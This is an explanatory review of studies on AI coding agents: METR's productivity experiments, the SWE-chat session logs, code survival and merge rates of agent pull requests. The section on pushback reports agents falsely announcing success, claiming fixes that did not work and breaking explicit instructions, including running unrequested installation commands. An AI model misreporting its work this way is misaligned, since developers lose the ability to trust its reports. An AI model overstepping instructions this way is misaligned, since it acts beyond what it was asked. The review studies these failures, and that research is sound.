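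A year later, in *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects, mostly with Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The developers refined a written plan before the agent started, sometimes with an AI's help, and did not always watch it work. Some started another task in the meantime, and one mentioned watching YouTube. Microsoft's developers had followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts, although they were also sharing a screen with a researcher. Park and colleagues separately analysed Reddit discussions, in which developers described putting more effort into the plan so that they could leave agents running for longer.

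This way of working fits neither of the 2025 strategies. The developer hands over a large piece of work at once, as in the one-shot strategy, but first supplies much of the expert knowledge that earlier developers gave as corrections. Some developers Park and colleagues observed also recorded project conventions and lessons in files that the agent reads before later tasks. These files supply some of the missing tacit knowledge, but only what the developer thinks to write down. One participant said that a plan never captures everything, and that the gaps "only become visible" when reviewing the result. The developer who recognised the slow tests in 2025 had a similar difficulty.

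It is unclear how common such planning is. Park and colleagues recruited only regular users of agents, who are likely to have settled routines, and picked the Reddit threads with the most material on supervision. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises research on larger collections of session logs, in which developers rarely specified tasks up front and mostly refined their requests as they went.

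Developers have kept up review more than live supervision, but their review can be superficial. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described in interviews how they controlled agents before, during and after the work. They found the code hard to review, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is risky because weak tests, like some in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, can pass incorrect code.

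Despite the frictions, later agents may be making developers more productive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that a Microsoft field study linked the adoption of command-line agents to a lasting rise in merged pull requests. Emerson Murphy-Hill, who also worked on the 2025 observation, led the study. The two strategies' 2025 success rates, 83% and 38%, are much less likely to hold today. Models that can finish larger tasks unaided should have narrowed the gap, though none of these later observations measured it.

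## METR's experiments timing developers with and without AI

The Microsoft study could not show how many issues its developers would have fixed without an agent. To answer that kind of question, METR ran an experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, in which 16 developers worked on 246 issues from their own projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each issue. The developers took 19% longer on issues where they could use AI.

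METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with more developers and better tools. By then many developers were unwilling to give up AI for even half of their work, so the second result is much harder to interpret.

### The coin flip

METR recruited regular contributors to large, mature open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

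Each developer listed issues they wanted to work on anyway, and split up any that would take more than about two hours. They estimated how long each issue would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. If AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, after a short training call. If AI was not allowed, the developer could still use search engines, but not AI autocomplete or any other AI tool.

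One issue came from stdlib-js, where a function that splits text into sentences treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the issue to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

Developers submitted each fix as a pull request, made any changes reviewers asked for, and reported how long they worked before and after the review. The measured time therefore includes the work of satisfying a reviewer, which neither SWE-bench nor the Microsoft study covers.

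Because of the coin flip, the developers' own choice of when to use AI cannot bias the comparison the way it can in an observational study. The experiment measures the effect of having AI available, which is not quite the effect of using it, since developers did not use AI in about 16% of the AI-allowed recordings that METR checked.

### From completion times to 19%

The 136 issues with AI took 34% longer on average than the 110 without. Part of this gap was bad luck, because the coin flip had put slightly harder issues in the AI group. The developers' forecasts show this. They had expected the AI group's issues to take 116 minutes on average without AI, and the other group's 106. Since they made these forecasts before the coin flip, its outcome cannot have influenced them. A rough correction divides one ratio by the other:

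```
ratio of actual times:                1.34
ratio of forecasts without AI:        116 / 106 ≈ 1.094
ratio corrected for difficulty:       1.34 / 1.094 ≈ 1.22
```

METR's regression makes a similar correction for each issue separately:

```
log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error
```

AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, so β compares issues with the same forecast. The regression estimates from the data how closely actual times follow the forecasts (δ), where the rough correction assumes that they rise in proportion. Taking logarithms also gives a few very long issues less influence than they have on a plain average. The result is 19% rather than 22%. Working back from the published interval, β is about 0.174, with a standard error of about 0.079:

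```
estimate:      e^0.174 − 1                     ≈ 19%
lower limit:   e^(0.174 − 1.96 × 0.079) − 1    ≈  2%
upper limit:   e^(0.174 + 1.96 × 0.079) − 1    ≈ 39%
```

An issue that would take 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it, and anything from 102 to 139 is plausible. METR also tried a method that accounts for chance in which developers took part, and this widened the interval somewhat. Since the lower limit is only a 2% slowdown, the interval would not have to widen much to include no effect. The experiment is good evidence against a large time saving for these developers, and weaker evidence that AI slowed them down.

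### What the developers believed

METR asked the developers for their expectations before the work and for their impressions afterwards. It also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table restates all the answers for an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
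| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

Having done the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%, so they were wrong by about 39 percentage points.

The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but their forecasts correlated fairly well with actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on issues where they forecast a saving of a third or more, and the slowdown was greatest where they had expected the smallest saving.

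Developers are unlikely to correct this mistake through experience. They do each issue only once, so they never see how long the same issue would have taken with or without AI, and issues differ so much in length that a 19% effect is hard to notice. Working with AI may also feel easier, although the developers in the study disagreed about that. After the study ended, 69% kept using Cursor.

METR regards this optimism as one cause of the slowdown. Using AI was optional, so developers who knew when it was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

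### Explanations for the slowdown

METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. Much of this evidence comes from comparing small groups of issues, so METR presents it as only suggestive.

Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent time instead on writing prompts, waiting for the model (4%) and reviewing or cleaning up its output (9%). They were also idle somewhat more often.

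Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so they often reviewed code that they didn't use. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then discarded everything and wrote the fix by hand. Of the developers, 56% said that they often had to make major changes even to the code they accepted.

AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of issues they knew well. One who maintained a very specialised part of a project thought "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". AI could help a lot with unfamiliar tasks. A developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) estimated that AI had saved three hours.

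A simple calculation shows how reliability and familiarity interact. Suppose that trying an agent takes 20 minutes of prompting, waiting and reviewing, and that the agent produces a usable patch with probability p. Otherwise the developer starts again by hand.

```
time with the agent = 20 + (1 − p) × time by hand

time by hand = 60 minutes: the agent saves time if p > 20/60, or 33%
time by hand = 30 minutes: the agent saves time if p > 20/30, or 67%
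```

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the same agent can help a newcomer and hinder an expert, and why a benchmark score does not translate directly into time saved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did much worse on issues from two of the experiment's projects than on SWE-bench Verified.

The other two likely causes are the size of the projects and the unwritten knowledge they require. Developers reported that AI made stray edits in large codebases and put changes in the wrong place. One explained that a certain line had to stay for compatibility with older versions, and that the model had no access to this information.

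The projects' high standards probably contributed to this cleanup, but they do not seem to have caused much extra work after submission. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on revisions with AI and 9 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. All of them said they submitted only high-quality pull requests, so they had presumably fixed most problems beforehand.

### Objections to the first experiment

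Lack of practice may explain the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR reports, however, that those who had used it were slowed down about as much as the others, and that leaving out each developer's first eight issues with AI made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the skill takes a long time to learn. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, reported having had more than 100 hours of experience. With both included, the effect is about zero, but two developers are too few to show whether long experience helps.

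Developers reported their own times, so METR repeated the analysis using the length of the screen recordings, where it had them. The slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the reported times for the same issues.

**Developers may have done more with AI.** If an agent makes it easier to add tests or features, an issue can take longer because the result is better. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, though this difference was not statistically significant and longer code is not necessarily better. Those who said that AI had expanded the scope of their work were slowed down less than the rest, when we would expect them to be slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown. This explanation remains possible, because METR did not measure the value of the finished work.

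**Developers chose the order of their work.** They could have done the no-AI issues first, while they were rested, and left the AI-allowed issues for later. No developer reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out.

**The setting was unusual.** METR acknowledges this and does not claim that AI slows down most developers. The developers in its experiment knew their code unusually well, and the issues they chose were small even by their own standards. The result is compatible with large time savings on small new projects. Earlier experiments on artificial tasks had found large time savings. In one by Peng and colleagues, developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a basic web server, a task with no existing code to understand and many similar examples in a model's training data.

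The models also improved quickly after February and March 2025, when most of the work took place. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant who works on the LessWrong forum's code says later models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, can do vastly more with less guidance. METR had expected more reliable models to change the result, and its next experiment tested this.

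### The late-2025 follow-up

The second experiment began in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wide use. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results that February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The new developers' projects were more varied, and some were small or recently started. The method was the same, but the pay fell to $50 an hour.

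| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR did not conclude that AI boosted productivity by 18%, although some readers took the second row as proof that it did.

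The evidence of a change since early 2025 is somewhat stronger. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, if AI's effect had stayed the same, a shift as large as the returning developers' would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and one as large as the new developers' about 3%. Better tools are one possible reason for the change, but the ten developers who returned may also differ from the six who did not, and AI may suit the new developers' projects better.

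### Developers who would not work without AI

METR nevertheless called its own data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even when they were paid and chose the tasks themselves. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed".

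Withholding tasks can distort the average time saved. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI makes no difference to the first eight and halves the time for the other two, so the average saving is 10%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment measures no saving.

The other problems do not all bias the results in the same direction. METR considered those in the last four rows of the table less severe than the first two.

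| Problem | Likely effect on the measured saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who rely on AI declined to take part | Too small |
| Developers withheld tasks they wanted AI for | Too small |
| Developers left some tasks unfinished when they could not use AI | Too small, if they gave up on the slowest |
| Developers did other work while agents ran | Too small if they counted the waiting time, too large if they left out time spent supervising |
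| The quality of the result differed with and without AI | Too small if AI's results were better, too large if they were worse |
| Developers chose tasks that suit AI | Time saved may exceed the value gained |

Timing tasks this way is especially difficult when developers run agents in parallel. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, each on a different task, that could count as 20 minutes per task or 60. This was less of a problem in early 2025, when developers usually worked with the agent on one task at a time.

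The two most serious problems make the measured time saving too small, and the cut in pay probably made them worse. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the real effect and thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It regards the data as only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

This reasoning relies on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up. In the first experiment, they badly misjudged AI's overall effect but were better at ranking tasks by how much it would help, and the reasoning depends on the ranking. AI probably would have sped up the withheld tasks more than the submitted ones, though perhaps by much less than the developers imagined.

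In an outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI saved developers 6% of their time across all the published data. On tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, the saving was 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most saved about 25%.

TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing. It assigned the missing tasks the extra time saving found on the most promising tasks, and assumed that the missing developers benefited as much as the best one in the sample. The overall saving was about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour large effects and does not present the figure as a best guess. The estimate could still be too low, because nothing in the sample resembles a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. If developers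 withheld many of those, no adjustment based on the submitted tasks would recover the true saving.

### Asking developers and counting code

These experiments become harder to run as AI improves, because developers give up more by working without it. METR considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task, which would stop them from picking tasks but make recruitment even harder. In 2026 it also tried several methods that do not require anyone to stop using AI.

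Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, a quarter of them software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected this difference because people use AI for things that would otherwise not be worth doing. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display, saving many hours on something that hardly matters to the project.

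There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, the period in which METR had measured a slowdown. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the respondents were different people with different jobs and were asked about value rather than time. But the developers in the first experiment also wrongly believed at the time that AI was speeding them up.

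Estimates based on transcripts of agent sessions have a similar weakness. METR (2026) treats its February estimate of time savings from such transcripts as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because developers use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Completing those tasks ten times faster therefore doesn't make developers ten times as productive.

Productivity estimates based on the amount of code produced depend on assumptions about the code's value. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded in July that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output there, assuming that a line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. METR later assessed the pace of Anthropic's progress instead. It estimated that Anthropic was improving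 its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

### One task, two models

METR's newest result, published on 30 November 2026, comes from an experiment in which every participant used AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

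This design avoids the main problems of the previous experiment. Nobody has to work without AI, so the developers keenest to use it have less reason not to take part, and nobody can withhold a task. Counting only active human time also makes it clearer how to treat the hours when an agent works alone.

However, this experiment is much less informative about real work than the first one. It was a pilot with a single task, which METR chose, and a script's running time is as easy to score as a benchmark. The participants did not have to satisfy a maintainer or fit their changes into a project they had known for years. The 1.8 figure also compares two models, so it does not measure how much faster either one makes a person than working without AI.

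## The SWE-chat record of developers' sessions with agents

METR had to persuade developers to follow rules about which tools they could use. Session logs don't require this, because developers work as they normally would while a program records what they type, what the agent does and which code they keep. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of such logs. The collection's September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with about 229,000 prompts and two million tool calls.

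Only one system answered each prompt, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page, so the logs cannot show whether another agent would have done better.

### From a developer's machine to the dataset

The sessions come from developers who installed a recorder made by Entire, a startup led by Thomas Dohmke, the former chief executive of GitHub. Bloomberg Government's *Former GitHub CEO’s New Company Aims to Sync AI, Human Coders* (2026) dates the recorder's release to 10 February 2026. The recorder works with several agents, including Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor.

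While an agent works, the recorder saves temporary checkpoints outside the project's normal history. When the developer commits the code, the recorder writes a permanent checkpoint containing the conversation and links it to that commit, as Scarlett (2026) explains on the company's blog. Developers who agree to public logging push these records to GitHub on a separate branch. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for these branches, keep the repositories whose licences allow redistribution, and remove names, email addresses and credentials.

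For each commit, the recorder also estimates who wrote the changed lines. It attributes changes made during the agent's turns to the agent, and changes made between those turns to the developer. Danjou, in *how entire works under the hood*, gives an example with 150 lines from the agent and 25 from the developer, which makes the agent's share 150/175, or 85.7%. If a developer adds lines to a file and later deletes some from it, the recorder counts the deletions against the developer's own lines first. If the deleted lines were actually the agent's, the agent's share is too high. Entire warns that line attribution becomes fragile when developers combine commits or mix their own edits into a commit.

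The 589 developers in the dataset are early adopters of a new tool who work on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Baumann and colleagues do not claim that the results hold for company code. Agents might do worse on a company's old, undocumented code, or better on its tidy internal libraries.

### What developers ask for

Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort the prompts by main purpose. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts), while 12.1% asked for new code. In the first version of the dataset, from April 2026, debugging made up about 13%, as did operations in the version-control system git.

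These shares are approximate. More than a quarter of the April prompts fell under "other", partly because the model classified each prompt without the surrounding conversation, and a reply such as "yes, the second one" means little by itself. Two people who sorted the same 90 prompts agreed on 76% of them, and the model matched the final human labels about as often.

SWE-bench does not score an agent's explanations. Its resolve rate tests understanding indirectly, because an agent has to understand some of the code to fix a bug in it. But an agent could produce a working patch and still describe the code in a way that misleads the developer about the next change. Researchers have begun to build tests from developers' prompts, as in *RealSWE* (2026).

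Baumann and colleagues also point out that agents spend much of their effort on things other than editing. Only 16% of tool calls edit or create a file with dedicated editing tools, and most of the others read files, search or run commands. This is weaker evidence against patch benchmarks, because agents also do these things when producing a patch.

Counting prompts also understates the importance of patches, since a developer may ask four questions about the code to make one change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead counts whole sessions, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In 56% of them the main purpose was to write, fix or test code, or to coordinate other agents, and in 14% it was to explore or plan. Another 17% were mostly for operating software, such as deploying it, and 13% produced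 data analysis or prose. A benchmark of patches therefore covers the main purpose of roughly half the sessions, but few of the steps at which a developer judges the agent.

### Who writes the committed code

Baumann and colleagues divide the sessions into three modes by the share of committed lines the agent wrote. They call a session "vibe coding" if that share is at least 99%. The label depends only on who wrote the lines, so it includes sessions in which the developer reads every line and changes none.

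| | Vibe coding | Collaborative | Human-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's share of committed lines | 99% or more | Above 0%, below 99% | 0% |
| Share of sessions, September | 41.1% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines, April | $0.13 | $0.05 | $0.07 |
| Median time per 100 committed lines, April | 12.6 min | 4.8 min | 8.6 min |
| Security findings introduced per 1,000 added lines, September | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
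| Security findings fixed per 1,000 added lines, September | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In the human-only sessions, developers used the agent for other things, such as explanations, debugging or git. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months, though the developers in the dataset changed over the same period.

By these figures, vibe coding is the slowest and most expensive mode, and in the September version it still uses about three times as many tokens per committed line as collaborative work. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the push towards full autonomy may be counterproductive. However, the cost measure favours the other two modes because it divides the agent's cost by all the committed lines, including those the developer wrote. If an agent writes 100 lines for 10 cents and the developer commits only those, the cost is 10 cents per 100 lines.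 If the developer also writes and commits 100 lines by hand, it falls to 5 cents, although the agent cost the same. The time measure has a similar flaw, since it leaves out any coding the developer did before or after the session.

The security findings come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with known weaknesses. Baumann and colleagues ran it on the repository before and after each commit and counted the new findings. In one example, an agent wrote code that inserted user input directly into a shell command, so an attacker could have added their own command.

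Vibe-coded commits introduced about four times as many findings per line as human-only commits. In April the ratio was about nine, so it is not very stable. A third of the findings come from one rule, which forbids referring to someone else's GitHub automation script by a version label that its owner can later attach to different code. Using such a label is a real risk, but it is weak evidence of how safely an agent writes a program.

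The overall rate is 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, which is possible only if vibe-coded commits contain at most about 6% of the scanned lines. The other commits must be much larger on average, perhaps because some contain imported or generated files with few findings per line. If so, ordinary handwritten code may have a higher rate than the table shows.

### Frequent pushback and high success ratings

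A developer's next message may accept the agent's work or push back against it. Baumann and colleagues count three kinds of pushback. In a correction, the developer redirects the agent, for example by pointing out a data field it had overlooked. In a rejection, the developer refuses or reverts the work. In a failure report, the developer says the result doesn't work, as when an agent said it had fixed a fault and the developer replied with a screenshot of the same fault.

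In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts, and this rate was similar in every mode. They interrupted the agent in another 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on the mode. One developer asked for a change to a README file, stopped the agent when it began running installation commands, and repeated the request word for word. Pushback and interruptions together affected 50.2% of prompts.

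Not every correction is the agent's fault, because the definition includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", and context that the developer had not given before. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a paper on simulating developers from recorded sessions, uses a narrower definition that excludes information the agent could not have had.

The 46% is also uncertain because a small language model did the labelling. On 100 test prompts, it agreed with people 79% of the time about whether a prompt was pushback. If it makes as many errors on the whole dataset, the true rate could be between 25% and 67%.

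*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports a far lower figure, about one breakdown for every 20 developer messages in command-line sessions, from a collection that includes the April sessions. It counts repeated complaints about the same problem as one episode, and a second check removed 46% of the candidate episodes because the conversation did not support them. This lower figure is closer to how often something has clearly gone wrong, while the higher one is closer to how often developers have to steer.

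In the same study, 49% of the episodes in command-line sessions involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction, and 27% involved an agent giving a false report about its own work, such as announcing success too early. (An episode could have more than one label.) Only 8% involved faulty code, the problem that hidden tests are designed to catch. The true share is probably higher, because developers often fix small errors themselves without complaining to the agent.

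Despite this pushback, 87.5% of the sessions in SWE-chat received a success rating of at least 50 out of 100. A session has about 13 prompts on average, so a developer could correct the agent half a dozen times and still get what they wanted. Some pushback may also reflect how easy a fault is to see. Work on user interfaces was among the topics with the most pushback, at 74%, though Microsoft's developers had fixed all five of their bugs in that area.

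A rating of 50 is a low threshold, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the ratings and was instructed to give 50 to 69 to sessions that made meaningful progress but left a significant part unfinished or had a known defect. The ratings are also imprecise. When two people rated the same 90 sessions, their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with the final human ratings was 0.60.

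Another reason Baumann and colleagues expect the success ratings to be too high is that the dataset may omit sessions in which the developer gave up and committed nothing, because the recorder never makes the permanent checkpoint for them. The rating instructions also treat a commit as strong evidence of success, which favours the sessions that are in the dataset.

Anthropic's logs include sessions that ended without a commit, so they help show how much the missing sessions matter. Among the logged sessions that had a clear goal and produced code, a language model judged about 89% at least partly successful, close to the figure from SWE-chat. The lenient standard therefore probably explains more of the high success rate than the missing sessions do. Anthropic's stricter measure requires full success and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a matching commit, passing tests or the user's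 explicit approval. By that measure, people in software occupations succeeded in about 30% of their sessions. This underestimates real success, because many satisfied users close the window without leaving such evidence.

Users who appeared to know their subject did better. Sessions by apparent novices met the strict standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions by people rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions that had the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value. Microsoft's much smaller study of 19 developers could not do this. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than Claude correcting the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert.

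In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than developers interrupted it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted it. The difference may be partly due to what each study counts as a question. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, even though they automatically approved more of the agent's actions. An interruption can therefore be a sign of close supervision as well as of a failing agent.

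### Two measures of surviving code

Anthropic cannot see whether people later use the code from a session. SWE-chat can follow it as far as the commit. Baumann and colleagues replay the agent's edits in order, mark every line it wrote, and check which of those lines are in the committed files. They report two rates:

```
coding efficiency  = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote
code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left when it finished
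```

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then, after a correction, replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. It has written 120 lines, of which 100 remain. The developer deletes 35, edits 5 and commits the other 60.

```
coding efficiency  = 60 / 120 = 50%
code survival rate = 60 / 100 = 60%
```

Only the first rate counts the agent's own rewriting as waste, so the second is never lower. In the September version, the rates are 59.4% and 65.4%. The small gap means that agents replaced only about a tenth of their own lines and that developers caused most of the loss. In April, developers deleted 42% of the lines agents had written and edited only about 4%.

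Both rates cover a selected part of the data. Baumann and colleagues could match sessions to committed lines unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases. They left out human-only sessions, in which some developers may have thrown away everything the agent wrote. The rates also exclude sessions abandoned before a commit. The share of all agent code that developers keep is therefore probably lower than 59.4%.

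Discarded code can still be useful, however. Developers sometimes move or rewrite it, which a comparison of lines can miss, though this seems to be rare. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that the code reappeared almost unchanged in 4 cases and in a loosely similar form in another 4. Code can also be useful without reaching the commit in any form. A developer may need a few temporary lines to locate a bug, or a rough draft to find out that an approach won't work.

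A high survival rate does not mean that the code is good. In April, coding efficiency was 59.0% in vibe coding and 38.2% in collaborative sessions. Baumann and colleagues note that the vibe-coded work may have suited developers better, or they may have examined it less closely.

### Why 44% became 59%

The April version of *SWE-chat* reported that 44% of agents' code survived into commits, and the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML still gives that figure. The 44% is the coding efficiency, not the code survival rate, and it rose to 59.4% in the September version. The code survival rate rose by a similar amount, from 50.3% to 65.4%.

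An appendix to the paper describes what changed in between. The number of sessions more than tripled, the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. If every session counted equally, the newly added ones would need an average coding efficiency of about 67% to raise the total this much:

```
(18,000 × 59.4% − 6,000 × 44.3%) / 12,000 ≈ 67%
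```

A shift towards vibe coding cannot explain the 15-point rise. Vibe coding's share of sessions only went from 40.8% to 41.1%, and the September average is higher than the April rate for vibe coding alone. Newer models may have written code that developers were more willing to keep, but the added sessions also came from different people, projects and agents, and the appendix does not separate these effects. In a dataset of this size, a single repository could make a large difference, particularly in April. The rise is therefore weak evidence that agents improved. It also suggests that neither figure is a fixed property of coding agents.

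### After the merge

Committed code may still fail review, or a project may accept it and soon have to replace it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked about 649,000 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source repositories through merged pull requests, recording when someone first changed or deleted each line, up to the end of 2025.

Agents' code lasted longer than human code in the same repositories. The hazard ratio, which compares the chances that a line will change at any given moment, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.93. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer. The ratio was 0.76 for agents that a developer typically supervises, mainly Copilot and Codex, and 0.95 for the more autonomous Devin, whose code did not clearly differ from human code. These results contradict the worry that projects merge agents' code quickly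 and then have to rewrite it.

The advantage depends on giving every pull request the same weight. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with 100 invented pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which the project reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches again. In this example, 91% of the lines changed, but only 1% of the pull requests did. When the researchers weighted every line equally in the real data, a few huge pull requests dominated and the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant.

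Other studies had reached conflicting conclusions, so the same team tested how much such choices affect the result. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), they analysed the code in 88 ways. The supervised agents' code almost never appeared to change sooner than human code. Devin's code appeared to change sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories when every line counted as independent evidence. But one clean-up can alter thousands of lines in a project at once, and when the researchers allowed for this, the number fell to 3, no more than chance would produce. They also applied the methods of five earlier studies to their own data, and in each case they could change the result by changing a single choice.

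## Pull requests written by agents in public and company repositories

The SWE-chat logs cover only developers who installed a recorder, but pull requests on GitHub are public regardless, along with the discussion, later commits and the project's decision. Researchers can see whether someone with authority accepted an agent's work, how long that took and what changed in the meantime. They usually cannot see what the developer asked the agent to do, or how many attempts they threw away before submitting one.

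### Finding agents' pull requests

Researchers identify agents' pull requests by traces that the tools leave. Li, Zhang and Hassan searched GitHub for pull requests by five agents to build AIDev, the first large collection, which they present in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). Devin submits from its own account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor begin the name of each branch (a separate line of changes within a repository) with their own name, as in "codex/". Claude Code adds a line listing Claude as a co-author.

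By 22 June 2025 the search had found 456,535 pull requests, 90% of them from Codex, which OpenAI had released in May. The later version of the dataset, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), runs to 1 August 2025 and has 932,791. Most of these are in little-known projects, and only 33,596 (3.6%) are in repositories with more than 100 stars. Most analyses use this smaller set. It has 21,799 pull requests from Codex but 459 from Claude Code, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so results for Claude Code are much less certain.

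These traces don't always show who wrote the code. If a developer deletes the co-author line, the pull request drops out of the collection and may be counted as human work in a comparison group. A branch with an agent's name can also contain code that a person wrote. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 merged pull requests from AIDev by hand. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, including 21.8% in which a person had too. People had written another 6.2%, and it was unclear who had written the rest.

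### Merge rates by agent and task

Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars to about 6,600 human ones, nearly all from the same projects. They divided the number merged by the number submitted, so pull requests that were still open counted as rejected. The second column below leaves out the open ones. The third column comes from *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which used 7,156 pull requests from the August data. The paper kept only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had commented on before the decision.

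| Author | Merged, of all submitted | Merged, of all decided | Merged, of those decided after outside comment | Median hours to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 82.7% | not measured | 3.9 |
| Codex | 65.3% | 75.4% | 77.9% | 0.3 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 61.6% | 71.9% | 6.9 |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 70.5% | 74.5% | 2.4 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50.3% | 61.6% | 2.2 |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 54.3% | 68.0% | 17.2 |

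Copilot's merge rate is 38%, 54% or 68%, depending on which pull requests are counted. Its agent had been available for only about a month when Li and colleagues collected their data, and nearly 30% of its pull requests were still open. People had a higher merge rate than every agent in both columns that include people, though leaving out open pull requests reduces their lead over Codex from 11.5 to 7.3 percentage points.

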